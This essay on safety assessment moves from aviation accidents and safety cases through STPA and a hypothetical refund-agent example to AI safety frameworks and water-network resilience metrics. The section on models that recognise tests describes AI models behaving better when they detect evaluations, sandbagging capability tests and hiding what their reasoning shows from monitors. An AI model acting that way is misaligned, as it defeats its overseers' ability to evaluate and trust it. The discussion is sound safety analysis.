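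According to the journalist Graham Warwick, the official report also identified a more ordinary problem than emergence, naming "inadequate software design and test" as the underlying cause. Someone had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly for a test, so the false signals did not show up, and engineers never repeated the test with the right wiring. The software met its written requirements, so whether it "failed" depends on the standard used. But the requirements were wrong, and checking a part against a wrong requirement won't reveal the error. A properly wired test of the legs and the software together probably would have caught it. This supports Leveson's claim that someone has to examine how the parts interact, but doing so here did not require a new theory of accidents.

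### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

Before certification, Boeing had rated an accidental activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is two steps below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The FAA tolerates a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. The assumption about pilots therefore relaxed the limit by a factor of 10,000. Under the looser limit, Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading.

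In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading that triggered MCAS and several cockpit warnings. In its later review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue. The second was that MCAS could reset and repeat its command, so pilots might have to correct it repeatedly.

Boeing had also used MCAS's good record on one aircraft as evidence about another. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company argued to regulators that MCAS had already worked well on a military tanker, the KC-46. But the version on the MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences.

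The FAA asked NASA and aviation authorities from several countries to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing's documents did not present MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The documents were also so long and fragmented that it was hard to assess whether the design complied with the rules. In a passage quoted by aviationnews.eu, the panel attributed this to the lack of a "unified top-down development and evaluation" of the function. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's certification plans, and that Boeing employees who did certification work for the agency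 faced "undue pressures".

A sensor gave false readings, so this was not an accident in which every part worked. A fault tree for the loss of the aircraft could have shown that the sensor's failure alone was enough to cause it, unless the pilots stepped in. The serious mistake was the assumption about the pilots. Tests of the sensor or the software could not have exposed that mistake, but a simulator test with all the warnings going off at once might have.

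Congress responded in December 2020 by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliner designs, and to make those assessments consider effects on the whole aircraft and realistic pilot response times. In 2024 the FAA adopted common criteria for safety assessments across an airliner's systems, including flight controls. Under these criteria, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The FAA also kept its numerical limits, so it accepted much of the criticism of fragmented assessment without giving up calculation.

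### The criticism of AI benchmarks

Leveson's condition about feedback loops is easy to violate with AI. Dobbe discusses software that predicts where crimes will occur. Its developers may measure and reduce the model's bias. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and use their discretion there, they will still make more arrests in those places, and those arrests become training data for the next version. A bias score from before the launch doesn't account for this loop, so it is weak evidence about the system a year later.

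Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, extends the criticism to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts. He objects that it mostly treats safety as a matter of whether a model avoids harmful outputs, which he would call reliability. Making a facial recognition system more accurate can make it more useful to someone who wants to persecute a minority. A weather model can be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden weather changes.

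Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. This follows if safety always refers to a stated use and "general-purpose" means that nobody has stated one. The argument is strong against certifying a model for every use, but much weaker against certifying one product, with fixed tools and users, for one job. For safety-critical work, Dobbe often advises choosing a simpler model that engineers can analyse.

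The AUC in *Unsafe at any AUC* is a common score for how well a model separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless requests. In the paper, Kroll and colleagues class benchmark results for bias, safety or alignment as properties of a component, which they consider necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They argue that treating a large model as a single component doesn't solve this problem, because it only hides the many parts, inputs and human decisions involved.

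They also include the developer's organisation in the system. A bias benchmark achieves little if managers release a product that fails it. They point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, as a better precedent. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, and they delay new features when it exceeds that limit. The measure covers the whole service, and someone has already promised to act on it. Managers can usually still overrule the limit, though doing so has consequences.

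Some of the disagreement with AI developers is about the meaning of safety. Kroll and colleagues, like Leveson, use a stricter definition and want a safety claim to cover every foreseen state of the system and its surroundings. No set of benchmark percentages could meet that standard. Whether benchmarks can contribute to certification without being sufficient for it is partly an empirical question. Dobbe, like Kroll and colleagues, argues mainly from accidents in other industries and a few AI cases. Neither measures how well benchmark scores predict harm in use.

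### Can anyone model the interactions?

Leveson's examples show that measuring the parts of a system is not enough without a model of how they interact. They don't show that such a model is impossible to build, and STPA depends on building one, called the control structure.

People who calculate risk can therefore accept the examples and keep their method. Once analysts know that unfolding legs can produce a false touchdown signal, they can add "software accepts false signal" to the fault tree as an event, with a probability close to 1 if the design does nothing about it. In another case in the handbook, a failing aircraft battery also cut the power to the system that should have cleared the smoke. An event tree can represent this as a conditional probability. On this view, STPA is a good way to find events for the trees, but analysts still need the trees to show how much each event matters.

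Thomas rejects part of this reply. He argues that a requirement is either flawed or not, so a probability between 0 and 100 per cent only reflects the engineers' ignorance. They should find out which it is and fix any flaw. That is right for a designer, but a regulator often has to decide while some ignorance remains. If flawed requirements had destroyed two of the last forty similar spacecraft, that record would be relevant to the next launch, even though the next craft's requirements are already either right or wrong.

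His argument about people is harder to answer. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, operators released hydrocarbons through a stack into the open air instead of using the required venting system. Supervisors had encouraged this shortcut because it saved time and had worked before. The chance that an operator would take it on a given day was high, and anyone who knew the plant could have predicted it. A fault tree might still treat it as a random lapse with some small probability. A calculation can use the higher probability, but someone has to observe how people do the work to estimate it, because general data on human error won't supply it.

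Machine learning makes the whole-system view harder to apply. STPA produces constraints, and engineers must then show that each part respects them. A driverless car, for example, must not steer towards a pedestrian, so its vision system has to recognise pedestrians. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that nobody knows how to specify precisely what a car or a person looks like in an image. Engineers have to rely on test data and estimated error rates, and they should expect errors. An analysis that starts from the whole system may therefore end with a narrow measure of one part, but it still establishes which measure the engineers need and how good the result must be.

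Occasionally one narrow measure is enough to deal with a hazard. If a train door's motor is too weak to injure anyone, the closing door can't crush a passenger, whatever the software does. Leveson prefers this kind of redesign. The motor's maximum force is a property of one part, but showing that nothing else could push the door harder requires an analysis of the whole door system.

### Does STPA find more hazards?

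The *STPA Handbook* reports that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many others, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. The handbook adds that STPA took much less time and money.

The comparisons with a hidden accident are the most persuasive, because a real accident provides an answer that neither team chose. But Leveson developed the method and Thomas teaches it, and the handbook cites presentations at the method's own workshops for details. People who volunteer to test a new method may apply it with more care than the old one. The number of causes found is also a poor measure, since a long list can include many trivial scenarios. Even if STPA always finds more causes than a fault tree,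 a certifier can't infer from that how many causes both methods miss.

STPA is also less distinctive than its supporters sometimes suggest. The National Academies list hazard analysis as the first step in ordinary safety assessments for most critical systems, before engineers set requirements for the hardware and software. Many engineers outside Leveson's school therefore also start with the hazards of the whole system. The methods differ mainly in what engineers look for, and in how well each method prompts them to consider commands, feedback and false beliefs as well as breakdowns.

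The results also depend on the analyst's skill. In 2012 Thomas described the use of STPA as ad hoc, with no rigorous procedure, and proposed a formal one for finding unsafe commands. Analysts still had trouble with the later step of working out why a command might go wrong. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal process for that step, partly because beginners get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Such a process can make omissions less likely, but it can't reveal a hazard outside the system boundary the analyst drew. Kroll and colleagues, who recommend STAMP for AI, warn that the more detailed an analysis is inside its boundary, the more easily people will mistake passing it for proof that the system is safe.

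## The case for an explicit safety argument

If an aircraft's new flight software runs for 10,000 hours without a critical failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another 10,000 hours without one is only about 50 per cent. But if the design and checks on the code also give them good grounds for being 95 per cent confident that the software contains no critical fault, the same test makes another 100,000 hours without failure likely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use this reasoning to explain how regulators can approve an airliner that nobody could test for a billion hours. Regulators also need confidence at first only in the first few aircraft over the first few months, and those flights then provide evidence about later ones.

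Engineers can conclude ten times as much from the same test result when they also have an argument about the design. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They think a set of measures can certify a system only as part of an argument that explains why the measures are enough.

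### The parts of a safety case

Engineers began writing safety cases with an explicit argument in the 1970s, and in the 1990s they started laying the argument out as a tree. The top of the tree is a *claim*, a statement that is either true or false, such as "this system's risk is below the limit". Sub-claims together support the top claim, and *evidence*, such as tests, reviews and analyses, supports the sub-claims. Some branches end in an *assumption*, a claim that the writers adopt without evidence and label as such.

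Bloomfield and Rushby call their version Assurance 2.0. They want every step to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. If the sub-claims only make it likely, the reasoning has a gap that may hide a flaw. Writers close the gap with a *side-claim*, which states the condition under which the sub-claims are enough. For example, when each sub-claim deals with one hazard, the side-claim is that the analysts found all the hazards and considered them both separately and in combination. The side-claim may still be in doubt, but stating it explicitly lets critics challenge it.

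Evidence also needs an argument, based on a theory that connects what was measured, such as a chatbot's refusals in a test, to something useful to know, such as its resistance to fraud. Aircraft software engineers have such theories for some of their tests, but Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers mostly lack them.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, also recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight of evidence is

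(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

Here P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. If a safe model passes a test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes 5 per cent of the time, a pass has a weight of 0.9. If the test is so easy that the unsafe model passes 85 per cent of the time, the weight is about 0.06.

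A *defeater* is a reason that would undo a step in the argument. Some defeaters undercut the evidence, for instance by showing that engineers tested an earlier version of the system. Others are evidence that the claim is false. Reviewers attach each defeater to the step it threatens and investigate it. If it holds up, the writers have to change the system or the argument, unless the remaining risk is small enough to accept openly. If it doesn't, they record why, so the next reviewer doesn't raise it again. The case is finished when nobody can think of credible new information that would change the decision.

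### A safety case for a refund agent

In a hypothetical case, an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message and the order record, then either pays or passes the request to an employee, but it cannot refuse. Separate payment software limits each automatic refund to £50 and sends money only to the card used for the order. The shop expects 5,000 requests a month and expects about 1,000 of them, each for at most £100, to go to staff.

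The shop's managers decide they can accept an average loss of up to £1,000 a month from refunds wrongly paid or wrongly withheld. The top claim is that losses will stay below this limit. It has three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's wrong payments cost at most £250 a month | No wrong payments in 3,000 test requests, and the £50 limit | The test requests came from honest customers |
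| No refund goes to a stranger's card | A review of the payment software | Someone has changed the software since the review |
| Wrong refusals by staff cost at most £500 a month | No wrong refusals in a check of 600 staff decisions | The checker used the same incomplete records as the staff |

The amounts come from dividing three by the number of trials, as before. With 3,000 clean tests, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the agent wrongly pays at most one request in 1,000, which is five a month, or £250. By the same method, staff wrongly refuse at most one time in 200, which is also five a month and costs up to £500.

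The total is £750, which is below the limit, but the top claim doesn't follow yet. The step from the parts to the whole depends on the side-claim that refunds can't cause serious losses in any other way, including ways that involve several parts at once. None of the tests in the table supports that side-claim, so the shop needs different evidence, such as a hazard analysis (STPA would do) by people who know how its refund desk works.

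In this shop, the side-claim is false. When the bank is slow to confirm a payment, the agent concludes the payment failed and passes the request to an employee, who pays the customer again. The customer was owed the money, it went to the right card, and nobody wrongly refused a refund, so all three sub-claims are still true. If one payment in 20 is slow and the average refund is £25, the shop loses about £5,000 a month, five times its limit. Another 3,000 test requests would not reveal the problem if the testers used a simulated bank that always replied at once. The shop can fix it by making the payment software reject a second refund for the same order.

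In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that missed hazards like this one are also the main weakness in aviation. According to them, no modern airliner accident has come from failing to check that the software met its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were inadequate, as with the 737 MAX.

The shop should also deal with the defeaters in the table. To answer the doubt about honest customers, it could pay outsiders to try to cheat the agent. If one of them got a refund with a forged photo of a broken vase, the shop might send every refund request that relies on a photo to staff. But that would increase the staff's workload and perhaps their error rate, so the shop would have to recheck the sub-claim about staff.

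The sub-claim about the card has a different kind of support. The software cannot pay any other card, so the shop doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would try. Bloomfield and Rushby generally consider arguments that a failure is impossible stronger than statistical ones. For example, showing that a civil nuclear reactor's core contains too little fissile material to explode like a bomb is more convincing than calculating that such an explosion is unlikely.

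Even a finished case would cover only financial losses at this shop under these limits. If the agent can see other customers' addresses, the shop needs a separate claim about privacy.

### Arguing from a system's purpose or a model's properties

The shop could have argued instead that the model inside the agent is truthful, resists prompt injection and refuses to help with fraud, so it is safe to use for refunds. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes this as a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and favours safe use. When engineers know what a system is for, they can identify its hazards and work out how dependable each part must be. A model that resists 99 per cent of prompt injections may be good enough for an agent with a £50 limit, but not for one that can empty the shop's bank account.

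Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the model as an untrusted component and have something outside it check what it does, as the payment software does here. Aviation regulators take a similar view of software. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft.

A company that sells a general-purpose model cannot write the shop's safety case, because it doesn't know about the shop. It could still supply useful evidence. For example, it might state that the model follows an instruction hidden in a customer's message in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, if the message is in English and under 500 words. This is a simple contract, and the shop can check whether its messages meet the conditions.

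Sometimes, though, a property of the model is enough to support a claim about every use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an "inability" argument about cyberattacks. One of the argument's main claims is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. If that is true, the developer doesn't need to know which products will use the model. But "any realistic setting" includes tools that other people may add later, and the developer has to make the argument again for each more capable model. Once a model can do serious damage, its developer has to argue either that it can be trusted or that safeguards will control it, and how well safeguards work depends on the setting.

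In the same paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call existential threats from AI remote and attention to them a distraction. AI progress since October 2025 has made that view harder to defend. Their advice to start from a system's purpose doesn't depend on that view, but it gives little help with hazards that a model creates for people outside any particular product.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government-commissioned inquiry, notes that the aircraft had a safety case, drawn up by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team. The safety case took nearly four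 years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had obvious reason to doubt this, because the aircraft were ageing and the air force was using them more heavily than before, so the 30-year record partly reflected lighter use of newer aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise.

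Haddon-Cave (2017) gave more details about the Nimrod safety case in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The safety case left 40 per cent of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in preparing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

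The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for support. Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. He was also wary of their diagrams, some of them yards long, because a complicated tree can give false comfort. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what people were doing.

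A bad safety case may be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for hazards. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He made that judgement in hindsight, but it is plausible because Nimrods had been leaking fuel since the 1970s. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter and giving front-line crews and engineers a major role in writing them. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, now lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guidance for inspectors.

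### Independent challenge, recorded doubts and stated confidence

Supporters of safety cases have three main replies to this criticism. One is to bring in people whose job is to find flaws. Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a *countercase*, a full argument that the system is unsafe. Anyone trying to prove that the refund agent would lose more than £1,000 a month would have good reason to ask what happens when the bank is slow.

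But the Nimrod project already had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. A challenger therefore needs time, access to the system and the power to delay approval, as well as formal independence. In an earlier speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) described a culture in the ministry that rewarded conformity over awkward questions. An outside reviewer can't do much in such a culture if managers are free to ignore the findings.

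Another reply is to keep every doubt visible until someone resolves it. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, nobody could have called the Nimrod case complete while so many risks were open. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score based on this idea, in which 9|10 means the case's writers have resolved nine of the ten doubts raised. The score is easy to understand but easy to inflate, because a team can score 10|10 by raising only ten trivial doubts. The one unresolved doubt in a 9|10 may also be the only important one.

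Writers can also state how confident they are. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and adds that such forecasts are right 95 per cent of the time. They tried to calculate their confidence in a small fragment of the cyberattack case, which had seven components that all had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component. With 100 components, they would need to be about 99.95 per cent confident in each, which is hard to justify for any judgement about what attackers will do.

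In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend that method for general use, because it does not account for the reason for having several sub-claims. If two independent checks support the same claim and leave doubts of 5 and 10 per cent, the doubts multiply to 0.5 per cent. But if confidence that the checks are diverse and independent enough is only 90 per cent, the new method reduces overall confidence to about 89.5 per cent. This seems too cautious, since the better check alone gave 95 per cent, but it shows how heavily the result depends on the claim that the checks are diverse and independent enough.

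When sub-claims cover different hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each, weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. In their example, confidence levels of 90, 95 and 80 per cent give a weighted average of 90.5 per cent. That may be the right figure for confidence that the system can deal with whichever hazard arises next. But a certifier usually needs confidence that the system can deal with all three hazards, which cannot be higher than 80 per cent, the lowest of the three levels.

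For the refund agent, suppose the managers are 95 per cent confident in each of the two sub-claims about losses, certain about the card, and 80 per cent confident that their list of hazards is complete. Their confidence that the whole argument holds must be between 70 and 80 per cent. No number of test requests could raise it above 80 per cent, and to do that they would have to look for more hazards.

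Such figures are subjective, and managers can misuse them. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers relied on numerical estimates although engineers had serious doubts about how a seal would behave in the cold. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods of calculating confidence in safety cases and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these problems, but they still put logic and challenge ahead of numbers. That seems right, because the numbers are most useful for showing which doubt matters most.

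Haddon-Cave also complained that safety cases sat on shelves once finished. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software that updates the case whenever a component changes and blocks a release that breaks the rules. In his example, a chatbot's library has 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 95 per cent, and its owner adds 2,000 with a score of 80 per cent. The software calculates a new score of 92 per cent. This is a fair average for the library, but the chatbot's answers could be much worse if most customers ask about the new documents. The software can apply a rule for combining scores automatically, but someone still has to show that the rule suits the system. Zhao's system also monitors the chatbot in use and restores the previous version if errors rise too far, which would catch some of these mistakes.

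### What AI developers conclude from their tests

AI companies, the European Union and the US government now have schemes for judging the safety of advanced AI. The schemes differ in who judges, what evidence counts and what the verdict covers.

| Scheme | Who judges | Main evidence | Subject of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company | Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | A model |
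| EU code of practice | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Model tests, risk modelling and, in many cases, outside evaluation | A model |
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI, in a review before each stage of use | A written argument with evidence | A model at one stage of use |
| White House accord | Outside auditors hired by the company | The company's internal controls | A company's process |

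Company frameworks usually divide risk into domains, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company tests a model in each one and promises stronger safeguards if its abilities reach a certain level. To conclude from these tests that the model is safe to release, the company needs the side-claim that the domains cover every serious hazard, alone and in combination. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and national frameworks they examined relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They compared the usual remedy to a fox guarding a henhouse, because it consisted of adjusting the model itself.

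The EU code, published in 2025, is closer to a safety case. It calls for developers of the most capable models to justify why the risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which in effect means naming some defeaters in advance. But developers still set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Separate reviews make sense because a model that is safe for a few hundred researchers may not be safe for the public. However, OpenAI still both writes and judges the safety cases, and approval for release does not cover what customers build with the model. Waymo's release criteria for its driverless cars come closer to covering a finished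 product.

The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. An audit of controls can show that a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but not that those tests were enough. Haddon-Cave similarly criticised audits of military safety cases for looking at the process and not the substance.

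### Models that recognise tests

All these schemes rely at least partly on a model behaving in tests as it will in use. But a model may recognise a test, perhaps because the scenario is artificial, and behave better than it otherwise would. In the earlier test, a pass had a weight of 0.9. If the unsafe model recognises half the tests and then behaves like the safe one, it passes 50 per cent of the time instead of 5, and the weight of a pass falls to about 0.3. If it recognises every test, a pass provides no evidence of safety. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model can recognise those too.

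Inability arguments have a similar weakness. A model that recognises a test of its hacking skills could deliberately do badly, and its developer might conclude that it needs no safeguards.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs that a model has noticed a test. This evidence is also getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, the developer therefore has less reason to conclude that the model didn't notice one. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

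A model's ability to recognise tests weakens a safety argument less if the argument doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The shop's £50 limit works whether or not the agent can tell a test from a real customer. The developer of a general-purpose model has few such limits to rely on, because other companies decide what the model can access.

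## The case that narrow measures support only narrow claims

The online shop's safety case failed because tests of the agent, the payment software and the staff didn't cover every way of losing money. Under the most cautious position on bundles, the shop would not have used those tests to make a claim about its total losses. It would have reported only that the agent made no wrong payments in 3,000 test requests. On this view, narrow measures are useful, but misleading when presented as measures of the whole system.

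Some of the best evidence for this position comes from water networks. Engineers want these networks to be *resilient*, which roughly means that they keep working through trouble and recover afterwards. Resilience and safety are different, but both are properties of a whole system that people estimate from narrower measures, and a town without water is in danger from fire and disease. In *Do resilience metrics of water distribution systems really assess resilience?*, Leštáková, Logan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 59 resilience measures and concluded that, strictly speaking, none of them measures resilience.

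### Fifty-nine measures of resilience

The review defines a resilient system as one that guarantees a minimum level of performance when parts fail or conditions change, and can recover afterwards. For drinking water, Germany's civil protection office sets the minimum at about 50 litres per person per day, the same amount Cape Town allowed its residents at one stage of the 2018 drought. The definition covers any reasonable emergency, including ones the designers didn't foresee.

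Leštáková and colleagues took four functions of a resilient system from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. They searched a database of scientific papers, read 129 in full and sorted the metrics they found by function.

| Function | What it involves in a water network | Metrics that assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | Preparing for pipe breaks, droughts or population growth | 34 |
| Reacting | Using valves, pumps and repair crews to limit the damage and restore supply | 26 |
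| Monitoring | Measuring pressure, flow and outside conditions such as groundwater levels | 1 |
| Learning | Using data from past emergencies to do better in the next | 1 |

Of the 59 metrics, 57 assess only one of the four functions, one assesses two and one assesses three. The review also checks whether the metrics address three properties of a resilient system: a minimum level of service, redundancy (such as a second route to each customer) and the possibility of recovery. About a third of the metrics address each property, but only two metrics address all three.

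Only nine of the metrics, or 15.3 per cent, are independent of the type of emergency. Another 21 deal only with pipe failures. Leštáková and colleagues suggest that metrics this limited arguably measure a network's robustness to particular problems, such as broken pipes, rather than its resilience. They would replace the general label "resilience metric" with narrower ones, such as "anticipation metric" or "reaction metric", and have researchers state which emergencies each metric covers.

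The finding that no metric covers all four functions depends on the definition of resilience. If resilience meant only fast recovery, a measure of recovery time would cover all of it. The reviewers acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a definition and that their own sorting was partly subjective. Models of pipes and pumps also understandably have no measure of learning, because the people who run the network do the learning. But if resilience is defined as the ability to cope with whatever happens, measuring the effect of a burst pipe covers only a small part of it.

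### Todini's index

One of the most widely used metrics is an index that the Italian engineer Ezio Todini published in 2000. It is based on spare pressure. When a pipe breaks, more water has to flow through the remaining pipes and it loses more pressure to friction, so a network with pressure to spare is more likely to keep everyone supplied. Engineers express pressure as *head*, the height in metres of a column of water that would produce it. The index is

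I = Σqᵢ(hᵢ − hᵢ*) / (ΣQₖHₖ + ΣPⱼ/γ − Σqᵢhᵢ*)

Here qᵢ is the demand at point i in the network, hᵢ is the head available there and hᵢ* is the head required. Qₖ and Hₖ are the flow and head from reservoir k, Pⱼ is the power that pump j adds, and γ is the weight of a cubic metre of water. The numerator represents the surplus power that reaches customers, and the denominator the surplus that would reach them if the pipes had no friction. In a network that meets all its requirements, the index lies between 0 and 1, and wider pipes raise it.

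Suppose a reservoir with a head of 60 metres supplies two districts without pumps, and each district needs 10 litres a second at a head of 30 metres. The index's denominator is 20 × 60 − 20 × 30, or 600. If both districts receive water at 42 metres, the numerator is 10 × 12 + 10 × 12, or 240, and the index is 0.4. If one district receives water at 54 metres and the other at exactly 30, the numerator and the index are the same, but any further loss of pressure at the second district leaves it short.

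An index from 1985 would have shown the difference, because it uses only the smallest surplus anywhere in the network, which is 12 metres in the first case and zero in the second. Creaco, Franchini and Todini (2014), in *The combined use of resilience and loop diameter uniformity*, criticise this index because it describes a single point and ignores how much water people use there, which means that one remote farmhouse could determine a whole city's score.

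Todini's index doesn't include repair, monitoring, learning or any change over time. It is independent of the type of emergency only because the calculation describes normal operation. Leaving out emergencies makes the index quick to compute, but its independence from the type of emergency isn't evidence that the network can cope with every emergency.

Zhan, Meng and colleagues, in *Comparing performance indicators for assessing and building resilient water distribution systems*, checked the index against simulated failures in three standard test networks. In the two networks without storage tanks, designs with a higher index generally had shorter and milder failures. The link was weaker in the third network, Anytown, which has tanks. Among Anytown designs with an index of 0.39, the average failure lasted from 5.7 to 9.6 hours. The New York network could avoid failures once its index was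 above 0.68, but Anytown could still have failures of 3.5 hours with the same index.

An engineer can therefore use the index to choose between designs for one network, especially one without tanks, but the same value means different things in different towns, so a regulator can't use it as a national pass mark. The simulations also left out earthquakes, contamination and faulty valves.

Other researchers had tried to improve the index by building a second measure into it. Networks perform better when a section is closed for repairs if their pipes have similar diameters, so the modified index gives more weight to junctions where the pipes match. Creaco and colleagues kept the two measures separate and used a computer to search for cheap designs that did well on both. In a simple test network, these designs performed better in emergencies than equally expensive designs based on either single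 index. Todini, who invented the index, co-wrote the paper, so he was himself recommending a second measure alongside it. However, the team also changed how they measured the match between pipes, so the improvement may not come entirely from keeping the measures separate.

### A score out of 36

The broadest metric in the review is water provision resilience, which Milman and Short proposed in 2008. It has 36 yes-or-no criteria in six categories: supply, finances, infrastructure, service provision, water quality and governance. A city gets one point for each criterion it meets. The score covers every function except learning, all three properties and the next 50 years. Leštáková and colleagues consider it the closest of the 59 metrics to a true resilience metric.

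Milman and Short wrote that they did not intend their indicator to "measure the adaptive capacity related to catastrophic events". They wanted to know whether a city could maintain or improve access to safe water despite contamination and changes in supply and demand. A city might be well prepared for 50 years of slow growth and still have no plan for an earthquake.

Every point counts the same, so the total also doesn't show which items a city lacks. A city can score 30 out of 36 in almost two million ways, and the six things it lacks may all be minor or may include the one it will need most.

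### Resilience curves

Many researchers start instead from a *resilience curve*, a graph of a system's performance before, during and after an emergency. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviews 273 publications that use such curves and traces them to a 2003 paper on earthquakes by Bruneau and colleagues. The line starts at the normal level, drops and then climbs back. Researchers usually summarise it with one number, such as the lowest level, the length of the disruption or the area of the dip.

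Very different curves can have the same summary. A town that loses half its water for ten days and a town that loses all its water for five have dips of equal area, but people in the first town can probably still drink and wash, while people in the second have no water. The choice of what to plot also matters. Poulin and Kane cite a study of a water system in which the number of customers served and the tank levels could diverge, as happens when a tank drains while the taps still run.

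They also warn against averaging many curves into one "expected" curve. Suppose a town loses its water on the first day only in half of all simulated storms, and on the second day only in the other half. The average curve shows half the normal supply on both days, which happens in none of the storms and looks much easier to live through than a day without water.

*Do we practice what we preach?* (Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte, 2025) goes further in its criticism. Most researchers define resilience as a capacity to deal with many kinds of event, but a single curve records only one event. If a dike holds back a flood, the curve shows nothing about the pumps behind it, although the town will need them in a worse flood. If a storm destroys a spare power line, the curve stays flat because nobody loses power, yet the grid is now less able to survive the next storm. Halekotte and colleagues want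 researchers to use several curves from different events, combine them with data on the system's properties, and always state which aspect of resilience they measured.

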